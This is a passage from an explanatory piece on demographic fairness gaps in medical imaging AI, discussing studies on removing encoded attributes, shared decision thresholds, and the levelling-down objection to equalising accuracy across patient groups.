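The preprint also compares ways of choosing a network without data from the new hospital. Across 42 external settings, the networks that encoded the least demographic information had smaller fairness gaps on average than those that had been fairest at the original hospital, and DANN did best of the six training methods. This supports penalising demographic features when a model will be used at another hospital, even though a small gap at the first hospital is weak evidence of fairness at the next.

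### Erasing the attribute or moving the threshold

The problem persists in newer models. In 2025, *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* compared a large model trained on images and text with radiologists. On five chest X-ray datasets, the model had consistently larger gaps between groups than the radiologists and underdiagnosed female, younger and Black patients.

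*Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (Askari and Golnari, 2026) provides more direct evidence that encoded attributes contribute to such gaps. Askari and Golnari removed the age, sex and race information that a linear classifier could detect in the frozen features of two networks, then trained small diagnostic classifiers on what remained. The underdiagnosis gap between patients under 40 and the largest age group fell from 16.7 to 5.4 points with one network and from 13.6 to 10.1 with the other. AUC fell by only about 0.01 to 0.02. The evidence on race was inconclusive, and with the first network the gap for patients over 80 reversed direction. The figures are averages of only three runs, and a nonlinear classifier could still identify patients' sex almost perfectly from one network's features.

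Other results suggest that many racial gaps have less to do with features. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) examined 117 chest X-ray models, each a simple classifier on frozen features with one decision threshold for all patients. Within each of two hospitals, no model showed a statistically significant racial difference in AUC. Yet false-alarm rates differed significantly by race in 107 models at one hospital, typically by 12 per 100 healthy scans, and in 54 at the other, typically by 6.

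If a model gives one group higher scores overall, more patients in that group pass the shared threshold, even though their ranking within the group stays the same. The group then has more false alarms and fewer missed cases. Among patients under 40 at one hospital, the typical model raised false alarms for 28% of White patients and 13% of Hispanic patients, and it detected 70% of the White patients' findings and 50% of the Hispanic patients'.

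Lotfinia and colleagues found the same pattern with networks trained on racially balanced data, and even with an untrained network with random weights. Changing how the features are trained therefore seems unlikely to fix these gaps, and they suggest examining the threshold first. But they didn't test separate thresholds, which would require knowing each patient's group. They also didn't show that AUC was equal across races. The typical difference at the first hospital was 0.060, but the test could reliably detect only differences above about 0.082.

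*Discriminating HFrEF vs HFpEF from chest radiographs* (2026) is a small study of a model that distinguishes two types of heart failure. The study added demographic information to the model's inputs instead of removing it, and also added patients' other illnesses. Together with data augmentation, these inputs raised AUC to 0.76 and narrowed the gaps between groups. Nobody has yet tested the model at other hospitals.

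### Raising the worst group or lowering the best

A gap can shrink because the worse-off group does better or because the better-off group does worse. The fall from 16.7 to 5.4 points in Askari and Golnari's experiment could mean fewer missed diagnoses among the young or more among everyone else. Both changes occurred in the lipstick experiment, where the gap between the best and worst groups shrank by about 36 points, of which 26 came from higher accuracy in the worst group and 10 from lower accuracy in the best group.

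Some objectives favour a classifier that is worse for every group. Suppose one classifier is correct for 97% of patients in group A and 92% in group B, while another is correct for 90% in each. With 1,000 patients in each group, switching to the second would cause 70 more mistakes in group A and 20 more in group B. But if training minimises the average error plus $\lambda$ times the gap between the groups, both in percentage points, the classifiers score $5.5+5\lambda$ and $10$, so the second has the lower score whenever $\lambda$ is above 0.9. An objective based on worst-group accuracy would always favour the first classifier, but it can still allow large losses in the better-off group because it counts only the worst group's results.

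Yang and colleagues warn in their preprint that enforcing equality between groups can lower performance for all of them. The corresponding objection to equality in philosophy, called the levelling-down objection, is that a change that harms some people and helps nobody can't be an improvement. It is especially strong in diagnosis, where missing one patient's tumour does nothing for another patient.

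There are three main arguments for accepting some loss at the top:

- The better-off group's advantage may depend on a shortcut. In the lipstick experiment, accuracy for people wearing both lipstick and earrings was 95.0% with the earrings input, but only 76.4% if someone switched that input to its worst value. Without the input it was 84.1% either way. A developer who expects the link with earrings to break would be giving up accuracy that wasn't going to last.
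- An institution that may not use an unequal system has a reason to collect better data on the group it serves badly. If it can use a system that works well for most people, it may never do so.
- People may value equal treatment for its own sake, or distrust a public service that is knowingly less accurate for them.

The first argument is really about accuracy in future use, and stress tests can check it. The second depends on the institution improving the system, since otherwise patients are made worse off for no benefit. The third is strongest where a decision expresses someone's standing, as in policing or hiring, and much weaker in a clinic.

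When groups compete for a fixed number of places, reducing one group's advantage can help another. If a hospital has 50 urgent appointments, for example, detecting more illness in one group can take appointments from ill patients in another. For ordinary diagnosis, however, it is usually better to improve results for the worst-off group through more data, a better model or perhaps a different threshold, and to accept losses in other groups only when the worst-off group gains from them.
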